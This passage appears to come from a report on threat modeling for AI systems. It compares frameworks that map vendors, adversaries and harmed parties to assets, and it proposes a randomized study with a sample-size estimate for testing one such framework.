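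Critics can also object that having access to a system doesn't give a provider a motive to attack it. Almost every vendor on the list is honest, and treating all of them as suspects wastes time and may damage good relationships. Grosse and colleagues similarly write that attackers act only if the benefit exceeds the cost. A team should therefore consider motive before spending money on controls, but not when deciding who goes on the list, because an intruder can take over an honest provider's access, as happened at LiteLLM.

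### Who can reach an asset, and who gets hurt

Two frameworks from 2025 resemble the provider table but connect assets to different groups of people.

In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) match four types of adversary to the assets each can reach. "Multi-agent" in the title refers to the AI agents that extracted threats from more than 300 articles.

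| Adversary | What the adversary can reach |
|---|---|
| Member of the public | The model's public interface |
| Collaborator with partial knowledge | The interface and some of the data and model files |
| Insider | Everything |
| Supply-chain attacker | Libraries, software containers and build systems |

A data vendor fits none of the four types. It can reach the whole training set, which Foundjem and colleagues class as data rather than supply chain, but it has no access to the company's build system. A team using these types would have to treat the vendor as an unusually well-informed collaborator or add a fifth.

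Unlike the provider table, the framework ranks vulnerabilities by severity and draws on several records of attacks. A neural network estimates the severity from code, model files and threat reports. Of the framework's 93 threats, 26 came from ATLAS, 12 from a public database of AI incidents and 55 from research papers. Foundjem and colleagues found several threats that ATLAS did not cover, which is a reason not to rely on one catalogue.

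*AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) starts with who is harmed rather than who could attack. It identifies 36 kinds of harm outside the system: 12 to consumers, 13 to people who do not use the AI, nine to society and two to the companies that provide AI systems. A "provider" is a possible victim in this paper but a possible attacker in the AIST table.

In the job-application system, the map would link the poisoned labels to a loss of integrity, then to unfair output, and finally to people who lose job opportunities because of it. A company could use the provider table to trace the path from the vendor to the dataset, and the map to trace it from the dataset to the rejected applicant. This would help the team rank threats, because they could see whom an attack would hurt before deciding how much to spend on preventing it. The map gives no probabilities, so the team would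 still have to judge how likely each link is.

### How to test the provider table

No one seems to have published a controlled test of Kawamoto and colleagues' table, so the case for using it over the alternatives rests on argument and worked examples. The JNSA's factory inspection system would be a good starting point for a test because, like the systems the table was designed for, it has its own training images and model.

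The researchers would first need to add information about suppliers, since the JNSA's list of the factory system's data describes each item but not who provides it. They would have to give every team this information. Otherwise, the teams using the provider table might do better only because they had more information.

They could then assign teams at random to the provider table, STRIDE+AI or a blank page with Dandy's four questions, and give each team the same time. Experts who do not know the AIST method would prepare a reference list of realistic threats, including ordinary software faults, attacks by providers and sources that nobody manages. Somebody would then rewrite all the teams' findings in the same format so that the judges could not tell which method each team had used. The judges would count how many listed threats each team found and how many of its findings were false or repeated,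 and check whether it proposed a control that would work.

Suppose scores typically vary by 20 percentage points between teams, and the researchers want to detect a difference of 20 points between two methods. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of teams needed for each method is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 20² ≈ 16.

With three methods, that makes 48 teams. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take four times as many.

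A second round some months later could examine the upkeep problem. The researchers would change the picture supplier and one software library without drawing attention to either, then ask the teams to update their work. They would record how long this took and how many teams noticed both changes.
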